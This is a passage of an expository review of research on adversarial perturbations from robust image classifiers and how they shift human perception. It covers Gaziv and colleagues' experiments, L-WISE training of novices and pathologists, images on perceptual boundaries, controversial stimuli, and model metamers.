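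Perturbations from the standard network had no targeted effect in this task, although the Google group had found a small one using an ensemble and side-by-side comparisons. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a real one of the target animal. Two photographs are typically 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a blend of about 77% dog and 23% frog. People chose the target no more often for these blends than for unaltered pictures. The robust network's perturbations therefore changed people's answers far more efficiently than blending did.

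People were still less sensitive than networks. To compare the two fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second robust network with the same design and training but a different random starting point. Like the participants, this network had not been used to compute the perturbations. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did to make errors equally often.

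### Other photographs, other animals and mixtures

Gaziv and colleagues then varied the starting picture, keeping the pixel budget at 30.

| Starting picture | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the main experiment's source | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

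The 51% rate is the best evidence on whether the effect generalises, because the pictures in that condition still showed one of the nine animals. An arbitrary photograph might not show any of them, so participants may have had no correct answer to choose. Noise probably gave the highest rate because it contains no object to compete with the perturbation, but Gaziv and colleagues noted that pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some of the targets.

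They also targeted nine new categories, including koala, octopus and zebra. They took 60 photographs of each animal and averaged the network's internal responses to them, instead of training a new classifier. They then altered a picture until the network's internal responses to it came close to that average. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment.

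In another test, the target was a pair of animals, such as a frog and a bird or a primate and a fish. Complete success would have meant that people named each animal half the time. The results fell short of this, but people's answers often shifted toward both animals. The rates are averages over many pictures, so some may have looked mainly like one animal and some mainly like the other. However, Gaziv and colleagues inspected individual images and found that the perturbations often merged features of both animals instead of putting them side by side. Mixtures of three animals were much harder to produce within the budget.

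### How much robustness is best

The network trained at a budget of 3 was the most effective, and the one trained at 1 had a weaker effect on people. The one trained at 10 was almost as good as the one trained at 3 at producing a chosen target, but it needed larger perturbations to disrupt people's answers as much.

Gaziv and colleagues ranked the networks by the smallest pixel budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time. The networks trained at 3 and 10 ranked first and second, with scores of 9 and 11. The scores further down are puzzling because the researchers say they looked only at budgets from 0 to 30, yet blending scored 47 and the network trained at 1 scored 196. The order of the top two is plausible, but the scores are not a precise comparison of the methods.

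The simple model of strong and weak features may explain why too little robust training works poorly. An attack with a very small budget cannot reverse all the weak features, so the network can keep using some of them. With too much robust training, a network may lose features that people rely on.

Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak when they compared the gradients of many networks with those of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate pictures. Following the diffusion model's gradient makes a picture more plausible. The resemblance was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness and declined in networks trained to be more robust than that, which were also less accurate. But they used another network to measure the resemblance, and they observed the decline only on small images. Their result fits the ranking by Gaziv and colleagues but does not establish the reason for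 it.

The type of network seems to matter less. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used perturbations to help learners recognise the correct class. A robust vision transformer worked about as well as a robust ResNet-50. The kind of robust training may matter more, since Gaziv and colleagues found a significantly weaker targeted effect with networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget.

### Longer looks

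In 200 milliseconds, people can recognise most objects but have little time to move their eyes. The tests in the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* included exposures of up to 800 milliseconds, in which people can usually look at two or three places and would have had a good chance of noticing a telling detail of the original dog. Even so, they chose a class other than the original about as often at 800 milliseconds as at 100, so the effect does not depend on hurried viewing.

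The test used a pixel budget of 20, so it did not cover the strongest perturbations. The perturbations were also untargeted, so the test shows that people continued to give answers other than the original animal, but not that they continued to choose a particular target. There is no obvious reason to expect the targeted effect to fade when the untargeted one does not, but testing it with unlimited viewing would be more convincing.

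### How small is a budget of 30?

Gaziv and colleagues call perturbations of up to 30 "low-norm" because random noise of that size raises people's error rate only to 13.4%. They also compare 30 with the distance between two photographs, which is typically more than four times as large.

People's tolerance of noise is very weak evidence of how they should respond to a change designed to produce a frog. Noise spreads over all 150,528 pixel values, so a random perturbation of norm 30 typically moves a picture by only about 0.08 in any one chosen direction, while a perturbation aimed in that direction moves it by the full 30. Noise would need a norm of more than 11,000 to move the picture that far in the same direction, but the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one is only 388.

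Distances between photographs are also a poor yardstick, because much of the distance comes from lighting, background and the animal's position. Darkening every value by 20 levels uses up the whole budget of 30 and leaves a dog looking like a slightly darker dog. On a mid-grey background, the same budget is enough to draw a black line two pixels wide and 600 pixels long. That line could go around a circle that fills most of the picture, and a competent artist could use it to outline a frog.

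This matters for the researchers' boldest claim, that every picture has "wormholes" nearby, small changes that take a viewer from one category to a very different one. The changes are fairly small in pixel values, but the artist's outline would also count as a wormhole, and nobody would be surprised that people could see it. It is more remarkable that a network trained without any data from these observers could find such efficient changes to photographs for many pairs of animals.

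It is also unclear how common wormholes are. A success rate of 60% could mean that most pictures convinced about 60% of viewers, or that 60% of the pictures convinced everyone and the rest convinced nobody. Some pictures may have had only two viewers, too few to distinguish these possibilities for each picture. Gaziv and colleagues say they do not know whether every picture has a wormhole, or whether wormholes lead to every category. They regard their rates as lower bounds because a network closer to human vision might reveal changes that theirs missed.

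### A fooled viewer or a picture of a frog?

If most people call an altered photograph of a dog a frog, Gaziv and colleagues count this as an error. They describe people's perception as disrupted and suggest that human vision has "bugs" like those in neural networks.

Two of them, Gaziv and DiCarlo, put the point differently in later work with Talbot and colleagues. They say the added features could be described as "hallucinations", meaning that the network and the viewer perceive objects that were not in the camera's view. In one of their pictures, something like an entire extra antelope appears in the foreground.

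What the camera recorded is a clear but odd standard for judging what an altered picture shows. If someone pastes a frog over the dog in a photograph, a viewer who reports a frog is right about the picture, even though the camera recorded a dog. The word "hallucination" also suggests that the viewer's mind supplied the antelope, although the perturbation had added antelope-like shapes and colours to the image.

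*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) takes the opposite view and treats such pictures as invalid tests. The study used 2,629 small photographs, altered by up to 8 levels, that a highly robust network had misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name what each one showed. A picture counted as valid if one person was right with high confidence or at least two of the four were right. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

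For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and say that they clearly depict the wrong class. Most of the other invalid pictures were ambiguous. Removing all the invalid pictures raised the network's score under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The three judges were not a representative sample, and as members of the team they knew what the study was about. Still, the result shows that an answer counted as a network's mistake can be the one a person would give.

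Research on handwritten digits had already treated people's new answers as correct. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered 100 digits by changing a limited number of pixels. For 48 of them, at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label. The researchers treated this label as correct and counted a network as wrong if it kept the old one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues similarly made small changes that affected how people classified a picture but provably could not change a robust network's answer.

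When a small perturbation changes people's answers, some researchers conclude that it fooled people, and others that it changed what the picture shows. The two groups disagree about which standard makes an answer correct, though they may agree about what people see.

Elsayed and colleagues had a reasonable way to tell these cases apart. They asked whether someone with unlimited time would still give the original label. If people see the dog after a longer look, their first answer was a mistake about the picture. If they still see a frog however long they look, it is more natural to say that the picture now shows one. The stable error rates up to 800 milliseconds suggest that many of the pictures made by Gaziv and colleagues fall into the second group, though they do not prove it for any particular picture.

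Some pictures may fit neither description. An altered photograph can keep a dog's body but gain a frog's eyes and skin, and a participant choosing among nine buttons cannot answer "a dog with a frog's face". Asking people to describe the pictures in their own words would show how many are mixed in this way.

The perturbations transferred to people, whether or not anyone was fooled. A robust network and most human observers changed their answers in the same direction when given the same altered picture, which rarely happened with perturbations from a standard network. This is good evidence that robust networks respond to some of the same features as people, but Reznik and colleagues point out that this partial agreement does not show that networks and people draw category boundaries in the same places.

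## Alterations that aid recognition or divide observers

Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations from robust networks that made people misname animals, but similar perturbations can also help people name them correctly. Novices who trained on such images, in a method called L-WISE, became better at telling apart moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, even in unaltered images. Another group made images that lie between two of a network's categories and found that people disagreed about many of them. The group then tried to push pairs of people toward different answers, and succeeded only slightly more often than chance.

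### Making an animal easier to name

Talbot and colleagues first checked whether a robust network's logits predict people's mistakes. They showed people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each, and compared the answers with the logit that a robust ResNet-50 gave each photograph's true class. The higher the logit, the more often people were right. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the photograph behind the correct answer had the higher logit about 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Several earlier measures of image difficulty predicted mistakes less well, even when combined.

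They then altered the photographs to raise that logit, using the same kind of gradient steps as Gaziv and colleagues but with the true class as the target. In a test with 62 people, accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% with an ℓ2 budget of 20. Accuracy improved more for photographs that originally had low logits.

Making the pictures sharper or brighter does not explain this result. Three ordinary enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network also had almost no effect.

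It is less clear whether people saw the original animal better or responded to something new. In some pictures, the perturbation strengthened contrasts on the animal. In one photograph, the perturbation blurred or nearly erased a buffalo behind the antelope. But a person who responds to an added shape, like the extra antelope in another picture, also counts as correct.

### From enhanced images to unaltered ones

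L-WISE, which Talbot and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses both findings to teach people unfamiliar categories. Learners saw 128 training images in eight blocks of 16 and were told after each answer whether they were right. They then classified 40 new images without feedback. These images were randomly chosen and unaltered, so learners could not do well just by recognising the perturbation.

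Training started with easy, strongly enhanced images. The first block used only the 10% of images in each class that the network scored as easiest, and this share rose by 15 percentage points per block until the last two blocks included all images. The enhancement began with an ℓ2 budget of 8, equivalent to about 5 levels per pixel value. The budget halved with each block, and enhancement stopped after the sixth. A control group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered images.

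In the moth and skin lesion tasks, learners sorted images into four classes with made-up names, such as "Ajax" and "Leda", that held no clues about the images. The tissue task had two classes of colon sample. Most groups had about 30 people.

| Task | Chance | Control accuracy | L-WISE accuracy | Gain in margin above chance | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 57.6% | 20% |
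| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72.3% | 23% |
| Colon tissue | 50% | about 64% | 68% | 33.1% | 22% |

The gains are percentages of the control group's margin above chance. In the moth task, the control group scored 22 points above chance and the L-WISE group 35, about 1.6 times as much. The largest percentage gain, for skin lesions, corresponds to only 9 points of accuracy because the control group had learned so little. The tissue result is the weakest of the three, with a gain of 4 or 5 points (p = 0.023). Training took less time because people answered faster, not because they saw fewer images.

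### Choosing easy images or altering them

Either part of the method could have produced these gains, so Talbot and colleagues also tested each part separately. They shuffled the training images in some groups to see whether the order mattered.

| Training images | Moth accuracy | Skin lesion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhancement, tapering off | 58% | 45% |
| Enhancement, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
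| Easy images first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone improved learning, without any selection of easy images. This is the important result for transfer, because it shows that a perturbation computed from a network changed what people learned, and that they could use that knowledge on unaltered images. No group trained on mirrored or random perturbations of the same size, so the experiment doesn't rule out that altering the images helped in some other way, such as by making learners look more carefully, though it is hard to see how that alone would make the order matter.

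Shuffling the enhanced images reduced their benefit, whereas shuffling the easy selection unexpectedly did no harm and significantly helped with moths. Selection probably works because the images are easier on average, not because they become harder over time. Combining enhancement and selection was not significantly better than tapering the enhancement or using the shuffled easy selection.

Stronger enhancement is not necessarily better. In an early trial on skin lesions, the budget started at 20 and fell more slowly. Learners' accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhancement ended, and they finished no better than the control group. Talbot and colleagues suspect these learners had come to rely on exaggerated features that real lesions show only faintly.

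### Possible side effects

L-WISE seems to have raised average accuracy without making people worse at any class. In all three tasks, L-WISE learners on average recognised more images of each class and were more often right when they named it, though the groups were too small to establish this for each class. For one moth species, learners recognised 63% of its images instead of 43%, but their accuracy when they named that species rose only from 46% to 52%, so they had evidently become more willing to name it.

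The perturbations can also make a category look too uniform. Strongly enhanced images of harmless moles tended to become smooth, regular blobs. This smoothness brings out a real difference from melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but it hides how much harmless moles vary. Most of the skin images showed pale skin, so enhancement might also make melanoma look more like it does on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that this could mislead people learning to diagnose melanoma on darker skin, where it often looks different and doctors already tend to find it late.

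### A trial with trainee pathologists

Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, reports a randomised trial in which first-year pathology residents learned to classify breast and prostate tissue. The main analysis covered 121 residents. The assisted group trained on easier cases first. They answered questions about each unaltered image before seeing an enhanced version, which they could switch on and off to compare with the original. The enhancement used a single large gradient step because repeated steps were more likely to introduce false features.

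On prostate tissue, assisted residents scored 74.3% immediately after training, compared with 69.7% for the control group. Their margin above chance was 23% larger, although they had trained for less time. Two weeks later, the difference was no longer significant. On breast tissue, the groups scored about the same at first, but after two weeks the assisted group scored 58.6% and the control group 53.2%. After seeing the results, Talbot suggested that assistance may have made the prostate task too easy for lasting learning and the breast task just manageable.

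Assisted residents also scored higher on prostate tissue after two months, at 66.5% compared with 61.8%. This is poor evidence for the method, because only they had received a second training session in the meantime. The extra practice could account for the whole difference.

A further experiment tested enhancement and selection separately and together on the prostate task, with 446 people from outside medicine. Both helped, and the estimated effects would raise a score of 60% to about 64% with enhancement alone, 68% with easy selection alone and 69% with both. Enhancement mainly helped on difficult test images and selection on easy ones. The advantage on difficult images disappeared when the two were combined, perhaps because the easy selection left out the hardest 40% of training images, where enhancement would have been most informative.

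Talbot also used a robust network to simulate learners, and searched for the sequence of skin lesion images that taught the simulated learners best. People who trained on this sequence did better than people who trained on random sequences. This result supports using robust networks as a guide to what people find hard, but it provides no further evidence about perturbations because the images were unaltered.

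### Pictures on the border between two digits

All of these experiments used perturbations meant to affect everyone in the same way. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked instead for pictures that different people would read differently. They started with handwritten digits and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a digit over many small steps. At each step, they also moved the picture along the gradient from one or two classifiers:

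x_(t−1) = D(x_t) − γ∇ℓ(x_t).

Here x_t is the picture with t steps to go, D is the diffusion model's usual step, ℓ is a loss and γ sets how strongly the loss influences the picture. One version of the loss is lowest when a single network gives two digits, such as 3 and 7, equal probability. Another is lowest when one network gives a high probability to 3 and a second network gives a high probability to 7.

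The pictures begin as noise, so there is no limit on how much the pixels can change. The classifiers had only standard training, and gradients from such classifiers usually produce speckle, but the diffusion model kept the pictures close to real handwriting. When it was left out, people could hardly recognise the pictures as digits and answered almost at random. Robust training served a similar purpose for Gaziv and colleagues.

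Wei and colleagues collected 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures from 246 people, who had no time limit and could choose any digit from 0 to 9. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about roughly half of the pictures. Some pairs of digits were much easier to confuse than others. More than 35% of the pictures between 1 and 7 divided people between those two digits, compared with fewer than 3% of the pictures between 7 and 8.

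These figures probably overstate how divided people were. Each picture received only about six answers, and a picture counted as dividing people if at least 10% of them chose each digit. One dissenting answer was therefore enough, even if someone had pressed the wrong button.

### Fitting a network to one person

If people differ in stable ways, their answers to new pictures should be predictable. Wei and colleagues first trained the networks further on everyone's answers, which improved predictions for these pictures by about 20%. They then trained a separate copy for each person, giving extra weight to that person's several hundred answers. This improved predictions of the person's other answers by about another 5%, with gains for 241 of the 246 people. The improvement was greatest on the pictures people disagreed about most.

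People differ consistently, but the difference may be in how they answer rather than in how the digits look to them. Someone who answers "9" whenever unsure would also be easier to predict from their own data.

Similar differences appear in other kinds of picture, though they seem smaller. With generated pictures of nine kinds of animal, individual models improved on the group model by about 2%. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used faces that lay between two emotions, such as anger and fear. Among 66 people, individual models did about 1% to 3.5% better than group models, depending on the network. Neither test was designed to steer people's answers. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) described a way to tune a model of a person's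 brain responses using that person's judgements of which images look alike.

### Steering two people apart

Wei and colleagues then brought 18 people into the laboratory and formed 18 pairs, with each person in two of them. Everyone first classified about 500 digits, and the researchers used the answers to fit a network to each person. For each pair, they made about 180 pictures that the two people's networks classified as different digits. For example, if Anna's network classifies a picture as a 3 and Ben's classifies it as a 7, Anna should answer "3" and Ben "7".

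The new pictures divided the two people between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than the earlier, general pictures did. When the two people were divided, each gave the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. If the general pictures achieved this half the time, as expected by chance, then with the new pictures Anna would have said "3" and Ben "7", as intended, in about 62 of every 100 such cases, and the reverse in the other 38.

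The direction of the answers is better evidence of a difference in perception than the improved predictions are. As in the 2018 experiment, a fixed preference for one answer cancels out if equally many pictures aim at each option. Wei and colleagues kept the set of pictures as balanced as they could, so a preference for one digit probably explains little of the effect. A more specific habit could still explain some of it, such as always reading a crossed vertical stroke as a 7 because that is how one learned to write it. The experiment does not show whether people with such a habit see a different digit or name the same shape differently.

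## Images on which robust networks and people disagree

Wei and colleagues designed their pictures to make people disagree, whereas Reznik and colleagues made pictures on which robust networks disagree and asked people which network was right. In their experiment, published in November 2026, people largely agreed with one another, but none of the four networks matched people's answers reliably more often than the others. Robust networks can evidently share some of people's sensitivities and still classify many pictures differently from people.

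### From transfer to shared boundaries

The boundary between two of a classifier's categories, such as "dog" and "frog", is the set of pictures to which it gives equal scores for both. A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer moves a picture across such a boundary. When Gaziv and colleagues moved photographs across a robust network's boundaries, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time. This result does not establish that people's boundaries lie in the same places as the network's.

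Wei and colleagues drew a cautious version of this conclusion from earlier transfer experiments, writing that networks and people "may share similar perceptual boundaries". Their data give it mixed support. Many of their pictures divided people, but one standard network's uncertainty about a picture hardly predicted how much people disagreed about it (a rank correlation of 0.08). After the network trained on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74. The low figure may understate how well the network matched people before that training, because all the pictures came from near some network's boundary, which leaves less variation to correlate.

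### Setting two networks against each other

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a stricter test. It uses images made so that two networks confidently assign them to different classes, so people's answers cannot match both networks. The method also avoids assuming that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, an assumption that caused trouble in the experiments where people changed their answers too.

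Golan and colleagues altered random noise until two networks detected different digits in it, such as a 7 and a 3. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. Images made with two standard networks usually meant nothing to people. When one of the pair was a robust network trained with an ℓ2 budget, traces of a digit appeared, and people's ratings tended to agree with that network's. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative network, which learns what each digit looks like as well as how to tell digits apart, but it still predicted a person's ratings less well than other people's ratings did. The same was true of every network in a second experiment, which used small photographs and 60 people.

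In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, Kriegeskorte said that such tests usually show that all current models are wrong, though some less so than others.

The early images were a poor test of where robust networks place the boundaries between categories, because images designed to make two of these networks disagree were often unrecognisable. A network trained only to tell dogs from frogs hasn't learned to recognise when an image shows neither. Labelling a meaningless pattern with confidence is a failure, but it doesn't show that the network puts the boundary between dogs and frogs in the wrong place.

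### A search among generated pictures

Reznik and colleagues dealt with this by searching only among pictures that an image generator could produce. Their generator, BigGAN, learned from ImageNet photographs to turn 128 numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. The search adjusted those numbers and two more that set the mixture of the two target classes. It tried to minimise

−log P₁(A) − log P₂(B),

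where P₁(A) is the probability that the first network gives to class A, and P₂(B) the probability that the second gives to class B. If the first network gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. It approaches zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time and moved toward the better ones for up to 500 rounds, without using gradients.

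The researchers chose four strong robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, along with four animal classes and four vehicle classes. For each of the six pairs of networks, and each way of assigning two different classes to the pair, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most strongly. This produced 1,008 images. They contain object-like forms, though some are hard to describe.

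Sixty people each judged 168 of these images online, with no time limit. Every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two options were the conflicting classifications of two networks.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Made to target it | 51.3% |
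| ConvNeXt-L | Made to target it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Made to target it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | Made to target it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four networks | Made to target other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

### What a score of 50% means here

The four targeted scores had to average 50% because two networks classified each image differently and people could choose only between those two answers, so every choice matched exactly one network. The average would have been 50% even if all four networks were very close to human vision, although images that they classified differently would then have been much harder to find.

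The evidence against the networks is that such images exist, that people agree with one another about them, and that neither network in any pair matched more than 58% of people's choices. Each network therefore gave the answer people rejected in about half of their choices about its images.

People disagreed with the networks even when they were not guessing about ambiguous pictures. When viewers said they were certain, their choice matched that of the majority of other viewers about 93% of the time, but the targeted networks matched it only 48% to 53% of the time. Agreement between networks and people was no better on images that all ten viewers classified the same way.

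A simulation by Reznik and colleagues showed that a network can do well even on images designed to expose it. They replaced the participants with simulated ones whose preferences came from one of the four networks, with enough randomness added that they disagreed with one another as much as real people did. That network then matched the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of choices, even on the images that targeted it. By the same arithmetic as before, the other three must have averaged about 38%. A network with human-like boundaries would therefore have scored well, because the search could make it disagree with its rival only by finding images that the rival classifies differently from people.

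A further measure takes confidence into account, so its scores do not have to average out in this way. Both networks can score above zero if people side with whichever is more confident. On this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores were not significantly above zero. The convolutional networks' confidence was therefore slightly informative about people's answers.

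### Why the test must target the network

The same four networks did much better on images designed to make other networks disagree. The search exploits peculiarities of the two networks it targets. A third network often has different peculiarities, so it is more likely to classify the image as people do. Testing a network only on images made for other networks would therefore miss many of its failures.

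However, targeting makes the comparison with people uneven, because people might have similar weaknesses but nobody can search for images that exploit one participant's peculiarities. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 17 additional networks, which were not used to make or select the images. These networks matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks exceeded chance by a little over half as much as participants did.

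Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to the 17 networks, because they went through the same general kind of robust training as the four that the search targeted and may have inherited some of the same errors. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) found that robust networks resemble one another. They used the internal activity of networks and of two monkeys' visual areas to estimate how strongly each image favoured one category over another, then correlated these estimates image by image. The correlation averaged 0.69 between robust networks with similar training, even when their designs differed. It was only 0.27 between robust networks and monkeys, about the same as the 0.29 between standard networks and monkeys and well below the 0.57 between the two monkeys. The monkeys saw computer-rendered objects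 on natural backgrounds, which had not been chosen to provoke disagreement, so the gap is not limited to controversial images.

More robust networks did not agree significantly more with participants, although accuracy under a strong attack ranged from 39% to 61% across the 17 networks. Accuracy on unaltered photographs and network size did not significantly predict agreement either. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant even if it were the only one tested, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

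### Pictures that a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) had already found that a robust network can still respond to images differently from people. A model metamer is a picture that produces almost the same activity at some stage of a network as a given photograph, although the two may look nothing alike. The researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the network's activity matched, then asked people to sort the result into one of 16 categories.

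Metamers from the last stages of standard networks mostly looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Robust training, unlike training on random perturbations of the same size, made metamers much easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than ordinary photographs. Among 25 robust networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised one's metamers far more easily than the other's.

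Robust networks and people can disagree because robustness only requires a network to give the same label to pictures that look the same to people. Pictures that the network treats as the same need not look alike to people, so a robust network can still put a lion and a patch of noise in the same class.

Robust training can even put the boundary between classes in the wrong place, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. For 87% of test digits, one network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer if each pixel changed by no more than 102 levels. But a change that large can turn one digit into another. When the researchers altered digits by hand within this limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

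Metamers also resemble controversial images in how other networks respond to them. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of the difference between a network and people therefore seems to be specific to that network. A similar pattern appears in recordings from neurons. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, some networks can predict which images from other networks will drive a neuron as intended, but cannot generate such images themselves.

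### How transfer and disagreement fit together

A simple model shows how a perturbation can transfer between two observers whose decision boundaries differ. Suppose pictures vary in two qualities, u and v, and both are zero for a certain photograph of a dog. A person answers "frog" when u exceeds 1, and a network does so when u + v exceeds 1. Following the network's gradient raises u and v equally, which changes the network's answer once both pass 0.5 and the person's once both pass 1. The perturbation always transfers, but it must be twice as large to change the person's answer, which happens to be about the ratio that Gaziv and colleagues measured.

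Yet the person and the network disagree about many other pictures. If u is 2 and v is −2, the person answers "frog" and the network outputs "dog". If u is −1 and v is 3, the person answers "dog" and the network outputs "frog". For an adversarial image to transfer, the network's gradient only has to point partly in a direction that affects people's answers. The two decision boundaries can still cross at a wide angle and move further apart with distance from the photograph.

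Reznik and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. Robust training controls a network's answers only within its training budget around natural images, which was 4 levels per pixel value for their networks. Beyond that, training does not directly constrain where a boundary lies, and their search could reach any image the generator could produce. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how far their images were from real photographs or look for disagreements close to them. A robust network's gradient is also useful well beyond its training budget, since Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with perturbations ten times as large.

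Robust training still helps in modelling perception, most clearly when a robust network is compared with a standard one. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared two such networks for sound, which predicted people's brain responses to natural sounds about equally well. On synthetic sounds for which their predictions differed, the robust network remained accurate, while the standard one's accuracy dropped to almost zero. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports a similar contrast in a monkey's visual cortex. A robust ResNet-50 and a standard one predicted responses to natural images equally well, but the robust one was far better at generating images that controlled the neurons. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted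 perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that small perturbations computed on robust models of human brain responses also affected other models, while those from standard models did not. They did not test the perturbations on people.

An important difference between the transfer results and those of Reznik and colleagues is how the networks were trained. All 21 networks in the 2026 study were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues got their strong effects from networks trained with an ℓ2 budget, and found ℓ∞ training significantly less effective for steering people toward a target. Networks trained with an ℓ2 budget might therefore do better on controversial images. They probably would not match people fully, since the ones Golan and colleagues tested did not, but nobody has run the newer test on them.

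All the images came from one generator and eight classes, and the search selected them for disagreement, so the scores do not show how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs. More than half of the class pairings paired an animal with a vehicle. With only two options, people could agree on "frog" because a shape was green and rounded, without seeing a frog. This is less likely for images they rated with high confidence, but only a longer list of answers, including "neither", would show how many of the pictures people would still place in the class they chose.

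## What the perturbations contain: noise, edges or features of the target

Perturbations made using some networks influence people, even though the networks and people classify many pictures differently. There are three main explanations for this influence. The perturbation may add recognisable features of the target class, such as a cat's ear. It may carry statistical regularities that people use without noticing them. Or it may merely damage the picture, so that people make more mistakes of every kind. These explanations predict different results in the tests that researchers have run.

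| Explanation | Flipped or mirrored control | Two targets, same photograph | Budget of 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable features | Weaker than the original if the feature makes use of the photograph; otherwise about equal when mirrored | Choices follow the question | No effect once people cannot make out the feature |
| Unnoticed regularities | Weaker if the regularity depends on the photograph | Choices follow the question | A small effect that people cannot explain |
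| Damage | Fewer errors than the original if the damage no longer covers telling parts | Choices at chance | Almost no effect |

Damage to the image cannot explain the two-target comparisons of 2023, because people's answers about the same two pictures depended on the question. The mirrored control is less informative. People preferred the unmirrored version, but they could have been responding to a subtle regularity or to a dark spot in the photograph that the perturbation had turned into something like an eye.

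### Erasing one object and adding another

Elsayed and colleagues looked for patterns in their 2018 images. Some perturbations broke up the edges of objects by adding ripples across them. Others strengthened edges, altered textures, or used dark regions, where a small change can be more visible. Adding 32 levels raises a pixel value of 40 by 80%, but a value of 200 by only 16%. Broken edges suggest damage, while new textures could be features of the target. These observations were informal, and the researchers did not test which changes influenced people.

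The calculation favors both erasing and adding features. In the earlier example with five classes, lowering the strongest rival's score helped "cat" as much as raising the best cat score did. If the strongest rival is the dog in the photograph, hiding the dog can help, as can drawing a cat.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, made visible how perturbations erase an object's features. They computed untargeted perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, which mostly cancelled out the noise peculiar to any one network. The average resembled a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features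 that identify the shark.

People who saw only the magnified perturbation picked the photograph's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network outside the 270 was right 56% of the time, but only 5.5% when the perturbation came from a single network. With changes of about 5 levels, the part of the perturbation on the object lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 82% to between 32% and 37%. The part on the background covered a larger area but lowered accuracy only to between 61% and 69%.

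The flipped control of 2018 could not rule out damage from negatives like these, because a negative of a dog hides the dog only if it lies on top of it, and flipping moves it out of place. It remains unclear how much of this damage the 2018 perturbations did, because they were targeted and came from ten networks.

Menn and colleagues found that targeted perturbations contained features of the target class. A hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock, and a Siamese cat gained orange fur and stripes when the target was a tiger. The researchers chose these closely related pairs because different networks would make similar changes. Networks can make a car more like a snake in many ways, so averaging their perturbations tends to cancel the features out. Perturbations that push an omelette toward "cat" may be hard to recognise for the same reason.

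### Self-attention, edges and shape

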